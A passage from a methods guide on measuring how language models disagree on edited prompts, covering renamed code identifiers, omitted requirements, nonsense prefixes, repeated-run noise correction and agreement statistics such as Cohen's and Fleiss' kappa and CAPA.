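- Misleading names suggest the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for 96 of the more complex LiveCodeBench programs, averaged over five runs.

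| Model | Original | Neutral | Ambiguous | Borrowed | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Surprisingly, misleading names lowered scores the least, by about 3 points on average, and ambiguous names lowered them the most, by about 14. The ambiguous names are look-alike strings, which are hard to tell apart as well as meaningless, so a model may mix up the variables. A researcher who used only ambiguous names would overestimate how much models depend on the *meaning* of names. The models also differ in ways that the original scores don't predict. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick were within 3 points of each other before renaming and 10 points apart with neutral names, while DeepSeek V3's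 score barely changed with neutral names.

How the edits rank by harm depends on the programs. On 37 programs from ClassEval, a collection of longer code with more descriptive names, borrowed names did the least harm, with an average drop of 2 points. Each program in a set this small accounts for almost 3 points.

Some of the accuracy lost when the names were changed may not have come from understanding the code. Le and colleagues changed the inputs so that each program had a new correct output. GPT-4o still gave the old output for 13 of the LiveCodeBench programs with the original names, compared with 5 with ambiguous names and 2 with misleading names. The original names seem to have helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

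Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared renamings in a framework called Face/Off, using four models that are now old. Their "confusing" condition takes a whole set of names from an unrelated program, so the new names are consistent with each other but misleading about the code. In one test, each model saw a piece of code and chose between a description of that code and a description of the program the names came from. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

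| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Names from the other program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

Removing the names barely reduced the accuracy of three of the models, but they chose the wrong description more than a fifth of the time when the names suggested it. These models could do without names here but still relied on false ones, and a masking test alone would mix up these two effects. Two models might behave identically under masking and differ under misleading names, or the other way round.

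Whether renaming keeps the meaning also depends on the model's task. Shen and colleagues gave models the opening of a function to complete, without the problem's description. One function computed the mean absolute deviation of a list, a measure of how spread out its numbers are. When it was renamed `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote code that counts even and odd numbers. The first line still computed an average, which should have been a warning. But without a description, a function's name is a large part of the request, and a programmer might reasonably have followed it too. The program failed the original tests, but those tests may no longer have been the right answer key.

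Shen and colleagues recognise that names can be legitimate evidence, so they added a task that doesn't require them. Three models had to state a variable's type, such as number or list, when the surrounding code already determined it. Across 317 variables, renaming changed accuracy by between -3.2 and +2.2 points, and no difference from the original names was statistically significant. Names seem to matter much less when the rest of the code plainly gives the answer.

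Renaming can also improve one measure while worsening another. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) reports a test in which models had to recognise known algorithms in code. With the names hidden, the models found 4 to 5 percentage points fewer of the algorithms, but the share of their reports that were correct rose by 5 points for a GPT model, 12 for Llama and 17 for Mixtral, apparently because hiding the names removed some false alarms.

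### Leaving requirements out

When an edit removes information, the natural measure is what each model puts in its place. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured this for travel advice, product descriptions and code explanations. They used 20 plausible requirements per task, such as mentioning visa rules or opening with a summary, each of which at least one of three human annotators thought important. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, with the selection rotated so that every requirement appeared equally often. Automatic checkers then tested the outputs against all 20.

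Yang and colleagues count a requirement as guessed if the model met it in at least 98 percent of outputs without being told to. This happened in 41.1 percent of cases, but in only 25.1 percent on two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning. The figure therefore depends heavily on the task and on who wrote the requirements.

How often models guessed a requirement depended more on the kind of requirement than on the model. Models guessed 70.7 percent of requirements about format but only 22.9 percent of those that apply in special circumstances, such as warning about the weather when it could spoil an activity. Overall, o3-mini guessed 44.7 percent and Llama 3.3 70B about 37 percent. These totals don't show whether the two models guessed the same requirements.

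Defaults also shift when a company updates a model. Yang and colleagues compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Between versions, performance fell by more than 20 percent on 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it.

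This shows hidden task assumptions more directly than a pass or fail on a programming test, because each check tests for a specific assumption. But a requirement that one annotator considered important is a preference, so a model that leaves out the customer support details has not necessarily made a mistake. Guess rates measure how well a model's defaults match a particular list of requirements.

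Somebody also has to think of the requirement before they can check it. Yang and colleagues estimate how many outputs a developer must read to discover one by noticing a violation. If a requirement is relevant to a share r of inputs, the model violates it in a share v of those, and the reader notices a share n of the violations, then finding it with probability P takes

N = log(1 − P) / log(1 − r·v·n)

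outputs. For a requirement that is relevant to 20 percent of inputs, which the model violates half the time and the reader always notices, a 95 percent chance of discovery takes 29 outputs. Comparing two models side by side may be quicker, since a difference between them draws attention to a choice that neither output would reveal by itself.

Stating all the missing information in a prompt also makes the prompt longer and harder, and the added difficulty can cause new disagreements between models. Models met 98.7 percent of requirements when each prompt stated only one. When a prompt stated 19 together, GPT-4o met 85.0 percent and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7 percent.

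### A checklist for the edited prompts

1. Make one edit at a time. To study a function name and a damaged description together, prepare four versions of each prompt: the original, one with only the name hidden, one with only the description damaged, and one with both. The effect of hiding the name can then be compared across intact and damaged descriptions. If it is larger when the description is damaged, the models were using the name to fill the gap.

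2. Add a control edit of about the same size that should make no difference. Shen and colleagues inserted a few lines of unused code without renaming anything. Three models lost less than 1 point at matching code to descriptions, but GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 78.3 to 64.0 percent. Without the control, a researcher would have blamed the next edit for damage that almost any edit might do to that model. Similar names are another useful control. On the same task, GPT-4o-mini lost 8.5 points with placeholders but had already lost 3.6 with names close in meaning to the originals.

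3. Have people check the edited prompts, as well as software. Shen and colleagues used a program to confirm that only names had changed. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) measured whether misleading names really lay further in meaning from the originals than ordinary replacements did, and found little overlap between the two groups. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o translate each reworded problem back into code, required the code to give the expected answer, and then reviewed 50 problems of each type by hand. Kunievsky and Evans made paraphrases by translating prompts through several languages and back, and had both GPT-4.1 and people check them. They warn that small shifts in meaning can survive, but argue that these are unlikely to explain differences between models, which all received the same prompts. That reassurance is too strong for a study of disagreement. A paraphrase that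 has become slightly ambiguous can split two models that agreed on the original.

4. Write the answer key for the edited task, before looking at the outputs. For a changed meaning, it should recognise the new answer, the old answer and other errors separately. For missing or unclear information, it should list the acceptable readings and say how to treat a request for clarification. If software applies the key, test the software against human judgement. Yang and colleagues' checkers matched a human reviewer 95.6 percent of the time, which is good. But if a checker errs independently on the other 4.4 percent, it will report a disagreement for about 8 percent of pairs of outputs that deserve the same verdict.

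## Running the models often enough to separate disagreement from chance

Even with a good answer key, one run per prompt can make two identical models look different. Suppose a model has a 0.7 probability of passing each prompt in a set, and a researcher enters it in a comparison twice, under two names. One copy will pass and the other fail on about 42 percent of prompts (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Six copies will all pass on about 11.8 percent of prompts (0.7⁶) and all fail on about 0.1 percent (0.3⁶), so they will split on the other 88 percent.

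A model could also score 70 percent by always passing seven prompts in ten and always failing the other three, in which case its copies would never disagree. One run gives the same score in both cases, so only repeated runs can tell them apart. Ismailov and Asanova ran each prompt once, so they cannot say which case their six models were closer to.

### Subtracting each model's disagreement with itself

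For a single prompt, let *a* be the probability that model A passes and *b* the probability that model B does. If the runs are independent, the models get different verdicts with probability

D = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b − 2ab.

Two runs of A differ with probability 2a(1 − a), and two runs of B with probability 2b(1 − b). These are the repeat disagreements, and their average is a + b − a² − b². Subtracting the average from D leaves

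a² − 2ab + b² = (a − b)².

Excess disagreement is the probability that two models disagree, minus the average probability that two runs of the same model disagree. If one model passes with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.3, they disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Two runs of the first model disagree with probability 0.18, and two runs of the second with probability 0.42, for an average of 0.30. The excess is 0.66 − 0.30 = 0.36, which is the square of the 0.6 gap between the models' pass probabilities.

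Two copies of the same model have an excess of zero, however erratic the model is. *Ask Again* (2026), a comparison of AI search services, contains an example of the other extreme. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first every time, while Perplexity named the same three other sports every time. If the verdict is whether Kambala comes first, each service has a repeat disagreement of zero, and the excess between Perplexity and either of the others is 1.

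The excess is the square of the gap in pass probability, so a small gap gives a very small excess. Models with pass probabilities of 0.75 and 0.65 disagree on 42.5 percent of single runs, but their excess is only 0.01. Taking the square root recovers the gap of 0.10. For a set of prompts, the researcher averages the excess across the prompts before taking the square root.

The researcher doesn't know *a* and *b* and has to estimate disagreement from counts. If a model passes *k* of *n* runs, the share of pairs of runs with different verdicts is 2k(n − k) / (n(n − 1)), which is an unbiased estimate of the repeat disagreement. The estimate of D is the share of pairs with different verdicts when every run of A is paired with every run of B. If A passes 9 of 10 runs and B passes 3 of 10, then D is 0.66, the repeat disagreements are 0.20 and 0.47, and the excess of D over their average is about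 0.33. Squaring the gap between the observed pass rates would give 0.36, which counts some chance variation as a real difference. The estimate of the excess for one prompt can be negative, and negative values should stay in the average across prompts because replacing them with zeros would inflate it. The runs also have to be fresh, because a cached reply or a fixed random seed can hide the variation that the repeats should measure.

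### How much of the disagreement is chance

When two models have similar scores, chance often accounts for more than half of their disagreement. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared very large numbers of model pairs on standard benchmarks and split the variation in their results into two parts. The first comes from each model giving different answers to the same question when rerun, and for pass or fail results it equals the average repeat disagreement. The second comes from the questions, and for two models with equal scores it equals the average excess disagreement. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, the first part was usually larger.

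Wang had about 1,000 answers from each model to each MATH-500 question. The standard error from the questions was typically less than half the standard error from reruns, so after squaring both to get variances, the questions accounted for less than a fifth of the total. When two models with nearly equal scores disagreed on a single run, at least four-fifths of the disagreement was therefore typically chance. These questions were unedited, and the share could be different on altered prompts.

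On CRUXEval, a set of questions about what short programs do, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 left the total variation about the same but changed its main source from differences between reruns to differences between questions. Single runs would therefore show similar disagreement at both temperatures, but more of it would be due to chance at 0.8.

The amount of run-to-run noise also depends on the task, so an estimate from one kind of task is a poor guide to another. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) tested agents that carry out tasks on websites, and rerunning an unchanged setup altered the outcome of 12.1 to 14.3 percent of tasks in its three main setups. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found less noise when three models wrote calls to software functions at temperature 0. Over ten runs, the verdict changed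 at least once on between 0.7 and 2.7 percent of the 150 tasks.

### Meaningless text before the question

Comparing an original prompt with an edited one requires repeated runs, just as comparing two models does, because a model's verdict can change between the prompts by chance. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured this variation with unusual care in *The Illusion of Robustness*, where they put blocks of nonsense before benchmark questions. Each block contained 10,000 tokens (about 21,000 characters) of random three- to eight-letter strings, excluding common English words, and left the right answer unchanged.

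Zhang and colleagues gave eight models 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and 500 each from MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). Each model answered each question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it (twice for each of ten blocks). The temperature was 1.0, and reasoning was off or at its lowest setting.

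Let Δᵢ be the pass rate on question *i* with the nonsense minus the pass rate without it. The average of Δᵢ is the change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues add two measures:

- Instability is the average of |Δᵢ|, which ignores whether a change helped or hurt.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average drop among the tenth of questions that dropped most.

If the pass rate rises by 40 points on one question and falls by 40 points on another, accuracy stays the same but instability is 40 points.

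Both measures come out above zero even when the nonsense has no effect. If a model has a 0.7 chance of passing a question in either condition, its pass rates over two sets of 20 runs will differ by about 12 points on average. The worst tail also consists partly of the questions with the worst luck. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise floor with a bootstrap, which resamples data already collected. For each question, they drew at random from the 20 verdicts without nonsense to build a pretend baseline and ten pretend blocks, then calculated both measures. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average of each measure from its observed value.

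The table gives the MMLU-Pro results in percentage points. The last two columns show the results after subtraction, and some differ by 0.1 from what subtracting the displayed values would give because of rounding.

| Model | Accuracy without nonsense | Change in accuracy | Observed instability | Noise floor | Corrected instability | Corrected worst tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
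| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Accuracy hardly moved for most models, but pass rates on some individual questions changed a great deal. GPT-4.1's accuracy did not change, yet its pass rate fell by about 20 points on the worst tenth of questions. Accuracy moved more in a few cases. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 on SimpleQA. Correcting for noise also matters, because it accounted for nearly half of GPT-5.5's observed instability on MMLU-Pro and 5.3 of the 6.6 points observed for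 gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond.

Subtracting a noise floor is a rough correction, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Where the nonsense has a large effect, chance adds little to the size of the change, so subtracting the whole floor removes too much. They checked their result by picking the worst questions using half of the runs and measuring the drop on the other half. The drop was 29.0 points for GPT-5.4, compared with 26.2 after subtracting the floor, and 12.0 points for GPT-5.5, compared with 10.0, so the main result holds.

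Squared changes can be corrected exactly for chance variation by multiplying the change in one half of the runs by the change in the other half. On average, the product equals the true change squared. This is the excess disagreement between one model's results on two versions of a prompt. Using separate runs can make a large difference. Zhang and colleagues found that the size of the change correlated at 0.66 with GPT-5.4's initial uncertainty about a question, but the correlation fell to 0.21 when they calculated the two from separate runs.

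The changes fell on different questions for different models. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.02. Noise alone could produce a low correlation, so Zhang and colleagues split each model's runs in half and compared the changes in the two halves, which had an average correlation of 0.73. At that level of consistency, a true correlation of 0.30 between models would have appeared as at least 0.22. The check is less convincing on Humanity's Last Exam, where the correlation between halves averaged only 0.50.

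An edit that affects different questions in different models can create disagreements between them or remove existing ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often pairs of models disagreed with and without the nonsense. Uncorrelated changes also don't show that the models follow different internal rules.

Which questions are affected also depends on the nonsense. Ten tokens changed some results, but for GPT-5.4 those changes had a correlation of only 0.08 with the changes that 10,000 tokens caused. With only two runs per block, the experiment can show the average effect of the ten blocks but not the effect of any one block.

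### Paraphrases and identical reruns

Faghih and colleagues instead turned sampling off to separate the effect of paraphrasing from chance, and attributed any remaining change to the wording. But a model can vary even at temperature 0, and they did not rerun identical prompts, so nobody can tell how much of that variation is in the results.

The risk is greatest for their count of questions on which a model got at least two different results across all the wordings. GPT-4.1 had such mixed results on 15 percent of questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but its most common result differed from its result on the original wording on only 3 percent. With eight or so paraphrases plus the original, a model has about nine chances to fail each question. If it passed each time with probability 0.95, it would get mixed results on 37 percent of questions even if all nine wordings were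 identical. Variation at temperature 0 is probably much smaller than that, but running the original wording nine times would have measured it.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that look at images of a robot at work and score its progress on an instruction. As a control for chance, each model scored the identical input ten times for each of 300 pairs of robot recordings and instructions. These repeated scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction, so chance explains very little of the instability across paraphrases.

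Chen and colleagues ran a similar control but overstate the result. They report that harmless changes, such as a generic sentence before the request, caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as reruns. Their rerun figure is the spread of the *overall score*, while their figure for the changes is the spread of *individual verdicts*. Averaging over 150 tasks shrinks a spread about twelvefold, which accounts for most of the ratio. Their appendix also gives the rerun spread for individual verdicts, and squaring the spreads turns them into approximate disagreement rates:

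| Model | Two identical runs disagree | Two versions of the prompt disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The changes clearly affected two of the models. For Llama 3.3 70B, they made no more difference than running the same prompt again.

### Settings to hold equal or disclose

Repeated runs cannot correct for differences in how the researcher ran the models. A provider can change the model behind a name, so a report should give the exact version, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and the dates of the runs. Chen and colleagues logged the version returned with every reply and stopped an experiment if the version changed. Alternating between the models during the same period also keeps a busy server from affecting only one of them.

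The temperature should be the same for all models where their providers allow it. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0 and GPT-5, which does not accept a temperature setting, with minimal reasoning. They attributed more than a quarter of the variance in these models' results to harmless edits they made to benchmark questions. They concede that this share is an upper bound, because they ran each prompt only once and the figure therefore includes chance variation. Chance inflates the figure more for whichever model varies more between identical runs, so it is a poor basis for comparing the two. If no common temperature is possible, the best course is to use each model's default, disclose it and report how often the model disagrees with itself when the same prompt is repeated.

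Reasoning effort is harder to equalise, because the same label produces different amounts of reasoning in different models. On MMLU-Pro, Zhang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b used 160 reasoning tokens per question at "low" and 2,041 at "high", while GPT-5.4 used 129 and 486. Effort also affects accuracy and stability. Going from none to low raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.2 to 87.9 percent and sharply reduced its instability, though further increases did not steadily reduce the worst drops. Reports should give the average number of reasoning tokens as well as the label.

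A limit on reply length can make models appear to disagree because the wordier one is cut off before it gives a verdict. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b at high effort would often be cut off before it answered, while GPT-5.4 seldom would. The limit should be high enough that few replies reach it, and researchers should report how many did. The system prompt, which contains instructions the developer places ahead of the user's message, should be identical for all models or absent for all. Consumer chat apps add their own system prompts, so their results shouldn't be compared with results from a programming interface.

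Refusals and unreadable outputs need their own categories. In the experiment by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini scored 19.8 and 15.7 percent on SimpleQA's original questions, but GPT-4o left 55.8 percent of them unattempted and GPT-4.1 mini only 4.4 percent. If one model refuses a question and the other answers it wrongly, a pass or fail measure counts that as agreement, which hides the biggest difference between these two models. Chen and colleagues found that malformed output caused 30 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's failures and less than 1 percent of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, so some of the disagreement between those two models is about format.

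Dropping refusals and unreadable outputs creates another problem, because each model then keeps a different set of questions. For TruthfulQA, Faghih and colleagues report results on 226 to 419 of 511 questions, depending on the model, presumably because they accepted a label only when at least three of their four automatic graders, including both from OpenAI, agreed on it. It is safer to count refusals and unreadable outputs as failures in the main figure and give a second figure that excludes the affected prompts for every model.

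### More prompts or more repeats

With a fixed budget, each repeated run takes the place of a run on a new prompt. More prompts make the result more representative, while more repeats make the estimate for each prompt more precise. Estimating excess disagreement requires at least two runs per model on each prompt, and the best number is often not much higher.

Suppose the budget covers 600 runs per model. On half of the prompts, each model passes with probability 0.7. On the other half, one passes with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.3. The true average excess is 0.18. The table shows the approximate 95 percent margin of error for different ways of allocating the runs, if the prompts are a random sample from a large pool.

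| Prompts | Runs per model and prompt | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | no estimate possible |
| 300 | 2 | ±0.056 |
| 150 | 4 | ±0.052 |
| 60 | 10 | ±0.060 |
| 30 | 20 | ±0.075 |

Two to ten runs work about equally well here, and 20 is clearly wasteful. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a general formula for a similar problem, in which models grade other models' answers. The formula implies that the best number of repeats depends on how noisy the verdicts are and how much the prompts differ, but not on the budget. A researcher with more money should therefore add prompts rather than repeats.

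That advice can't be followed once there are no more prompts to add, as would happen with 50 LeetCode problems. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) looked at how best to estimate accuracy on the benchmark MMLU. Differences between questions made up about 80 percent of the variance, so its method first added more questions and, once it had used all 200, added new wordings of the prompt. For altered prompts, the equivalent of new wordings is several versions of the same edit, such as different placeholder names. The original prompts need repeats as well.

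Some methods run a question more often when its results vary more. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes running a small pilot on every question, then adding runs in proportion to the standard deviation of each question's results. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute method that stops testing a question once its estimate is precise or stable enough. On an evaluation with 200 questions and ten runs of each, it reached equivalent conclusions with 57 to 97 percent fewer runs. The method in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) also decides how to divide runs between new tasks and repeats. With 1,100 outputs per model configuration on LiveCodeBench, its confidence intervals were narrower than those from random sampling in 15 of 16 cases, by a median of 30.6 percent.

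These savings apply to estimates of performance, but stopping early can badly distort estimates of repeat disagreement. A researcher might run each prompt twice, stop if the verdicts match and add many more runs if they don't. If the model passes each prompt with probability 0.7, 58 percent of prompts would stop with a measured repeat disagreement of zero, and the rest would settle near the true value of 0.42. The average would be about 0.18, less than half the true value, so the excess disagreement would come out too high. Researchers measuring disagreement should give every prompt the same number of runs, and use any extra runs on the most variable prompts only to study those prompts.

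## Calculating how much the models disagree

After the runs, a researcher has a grid of verdicts, one for each model on each prompt, and must reduce it to a few numbers. Papers use "agreement" for several statistics, which can rank the same pairs of models in opposite orders.

### Ten questions and three models

Suppose three models each answer ten multiple-choice questions once. Each question has four options, and an edit has changed which one is right. In the table, "old" is the option that was right before the edit, and "x" is another wrong option.

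| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right | right |
| 6 | right | right | old |
| 7 | right | old | right |
| 8 | old | right | x |
| 9 | old | old | old |
| 10 | old | x | x |

Models A and B each pass seven questions, and C passes six.

The unanimity rate is 70 percent, because all three models pass five questions and all three fail two. It is the share of questions on which the choice of model makes no difference to the verdict. A single outlying model can lower the rate sharply. Adding a fourth model that failed every question would lower it to 20 percent, even though the other three would agree as often as before. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, reported a looser measure alongside the unanimity rate. They asked four chat models which way each letter E on an eye chart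 pointed. In the models' fast mode, all four gave the same direction for 31.8 percent of the letters, and at least three agreed for 68.9 percent.

Average pairwise disagreement is the chance that swapping one model for another changes the verdict. A and B differ on two questions, A and C on one, and B and C on three, so the average is two questions out of ten, or 20 percent. In a panel of three, this average is always two-thirds of the share of questions that split the panel, because two of the three pairs disagree whenever the panel splits two to one.

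Neither number allows for the pass rates. Cohen's kappa does, for two models at a time:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Pₒ is the observed share of questions on which the two models get the same verdict. Pₑ is the share expected if they failed independently, which for pass rates *a* and *b* is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). For A and B, Pₑ is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 and Pₒ is 0.80, so kappa is 0.22 / 0.42 = 0.52. A kappa of 1 means the models always get the same verdict, and 0 means they do so as often as independent models would. Statisticians first used kappa to compare people sorting items into categories. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applied it to the right and wrong answers of image classifiers, under the name "error consistency".

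Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa as a rate of copying. Suppose models A and B have the same pass rate, and B copies A's result some of the time and otherwise passes or fails at random. Kappa is then the share of A's results that B copies. For example, kappa would be 0.52 if B copied just over half of A's results.

Kappa becomes hard to interpret when the pass rates differ a lot. If one model passes 95 percent of prompts and another 65 percent, they must disagree on at least 30 percent, and kappa cannot exceed 0.18 even if the stronger model fails only where the weaker one does. Klein and colleagues show that kappa is 0 whenever exactly one model passes every prompt, and undefined when both do.

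Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to a whole panel. For pass or fail verdicts, it is 1 − *D* / [2*p*(1 − *p*)], where *D* is the average pairwise disagreement and *p* is the pass rate of all the models pooled. In the example, *D* is 0.20 and *p* is 20/30, so Fleiss' kappa is 1 − 0.20 / 0.444 = 0.55.

Pooling the pass rates has a cost. Two models that pass 40 and 80 percent of prompts and get the same verdict on 52 percent have a Fleiss' kappa of 0 but a Cohen's kappa of 0.14. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, prefer to keep each model's own pass rate for this reason. (Their illustration has models with accuracies of 20 and 80 percent agreeing half the time, which can't happen, because such models can get the same verdict on at most 40 percent of questions.)

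A low kappa also doesn't establish that two models differ. Suppose a model passes every prompt with probability 0.7. Two copies of it have a kappa of about 0, because their results are independent, and an excess disagreement of 0, because they are the same model. Kappa compares a pair's disagreement rate to the rate expected if the two models failed independently, whereas excess disagreement compares it to the rate between two runs of one model.

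### When both models are wrong

A and C have the highest kappa of any pair on pass-or-fail verdicts, at 0.78. But they gave the same answer to only one of the three questions they both failed. On question 8, A ignored the edit while C made a different mistake, and a pass-or-fail measure counts this as agreement.

On an eye chart where every E pointed up, Claude and Gemini both scored 0.0 percent in fast mode, which is perfect agreement by verdict. Claude usually read "up" as "down", while in most of its errors across all the charts, Gemini answered "right".

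Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure agreement on the same wrong answer. They ran each model five times per question and compared every run of one model with every run of the other, which makes up to 25 pairings. Their measure is

(pairings in which both models give the same wrong answer) / (pairings in which at least one model is wrong).

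In the example, wrong-answer agreement is 1/4 for A and B, 1/4 for A and C, and 2/5 for B and C. B and C have the highest rate even though their kappa is the lowest.

Some of these matches are chance. Tieman and Markou estimate how many to expect as

[wᵢwⱼ / (wᵢ + wⱼ − wᵢwⱼ)] × h.

Here wᵢ and wⱼ are the two models' error rates, and the fraction is the chance that both are wrong when at least one is. The factor *h* is the chance that two wrong answers coincide, estimated for each question from all the *other* models in the panel and then averaged. For A and C, the fraction is 0.12 / 0.58 = 0.21. If wrong answers spread evenly over three options, *h* is 1/3 and the rate expected by chance is 7 percent. If one wrong option is so tempting that *h* is 0.9, the expected rate is 19 percent, which makes the observed 25 percent much less remarkable.

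For edited prompts, this correction can remove too much. The old answer is the most tempting wrong answer, and if every model in the panel falls back on it, *h* is close to 1 and the correction treats the shared error as part of the baseline. The corrected figure shows whether two models resemble each other more than the rest of the panel does. A researcher also needs the uncorrected share to find out whether the whole panel ignores the edit. In a panel of six, only four models remain to estimate *h*, so the estimate may be very noisy.

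Tieman and Markou concede that their measure combines how often both models fail with how often they then choose the same wrong answer. These two rates are easy to report separately. A and C both fail on three of the four questions that at least one of them fails, and choose the same wrong answer on one of those three. B and C both fail on two of the five questions that at least one of them fails, and choose the same wrong answer on both.

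Goel and colleagues' measure is called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It uses the same formula as kappa but counts two models as agreeing only if they give the same *answer*, right or wrong. With *k* options per question, the expected agreement is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1),

which assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. A and C give the same answer to seven questions, and so do B and C. The expected agreement is 0.46 for both pairs, so both have a CAPA of 0.44, although their kappas were 0.78 and 0.35.

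CAPA can also use the probability that each model assigns to each option, so that a model split 51 to 49 does not count as the opposite of one split 49 to 51. If a provider doesn't reveal these probabilities, the share of repeated runs in which the model picks each option is a reasonable substitute. For free-form answers, Goel and colleagues set the chance of matching wrong answers to zero. Zero is sensible for unedited questions with many possible wrong answers, but it is too low when every model has learned the answer to the original question and may repeat it.

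Tieman and Markou found that their corrected measure ranked pairs of models much as CAPA did on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.98. The choice of measure probably matters more for edited prompts, where one wrong answer stands out.

| Measure | Question it answers | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity rate | How often does the choice among these models make no difference to the verdict? | 70% |
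| Average pairwise disagreement | How often would swapping one model for another change the verdict? | 20% |
| Cohen's kappa | Do two models get the same verdicts more often than their pass rates predict? | A–B 0.52, A–C 0.78, B–C 0.35 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Does the panel as a whole? | 0.55 |
| Same wrong answer | When at least one of two models is wrong, how often do both give the same wrong answer? | A–B 25%, A–C 25%, B–C 40% |
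| CAPA | Do two models give the same answers more often than their accuracies predict? | A–B 0.38, A–C 0.44, B–C 0.44 |

Researchers should say whether they calculated a kappa from verdicts or from answers. Wasif and colleagues calculated their Fleiss' kappa for the eye charts (0.37 in fast mode, 0.53 with extended reasoning) from the directions the models named, so neither value is comparable with a kappa calculated from passes and failures.

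### The effect of panel size and pass rate

If *n* models each pass a prompt with probability *p*, independently of one another, they are unanimous with probability

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table gives the result in percent.

| Pass rate | 2 models | 3 models | 6 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91 | 86 | 74 |
| 85% | 75 | 62 | 38 |
| 65% | 55 | 32 | 8 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 3 |

Unanimity falls along each row because each added model may differ from the rest. It falls down each column because disagreement is most likely when passes and failures are equally common. Two independent models disagree on 9.5 percent of prompts when each passes 95 percent, and on half when each passes 50 percent.

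Shuffling is another way to find the chance level. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) counted the questions on which models that can read images did equally well with the image removed. The raw share varied by 14.2 percentage points depending on which two or three models they included. They then shuffled the no-image results across the questions, counted again and subtracted the second share from the first. The difference varied by only 4.6 points. The same method works for disagreement, with each model's verdicts shuffled separately.

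### Recalculating the LeetCode figures

The formula lets us test the claim that models diverge once the function name is gone. Chance-corrected agreement is observed unanimity minus expected unanimity, divided by 1 minus expected unanimity. For three models, this is exactly Fleiss' kappa. The calculation below is approximate because it uses only the percentages that Ismailov and Asanova published.

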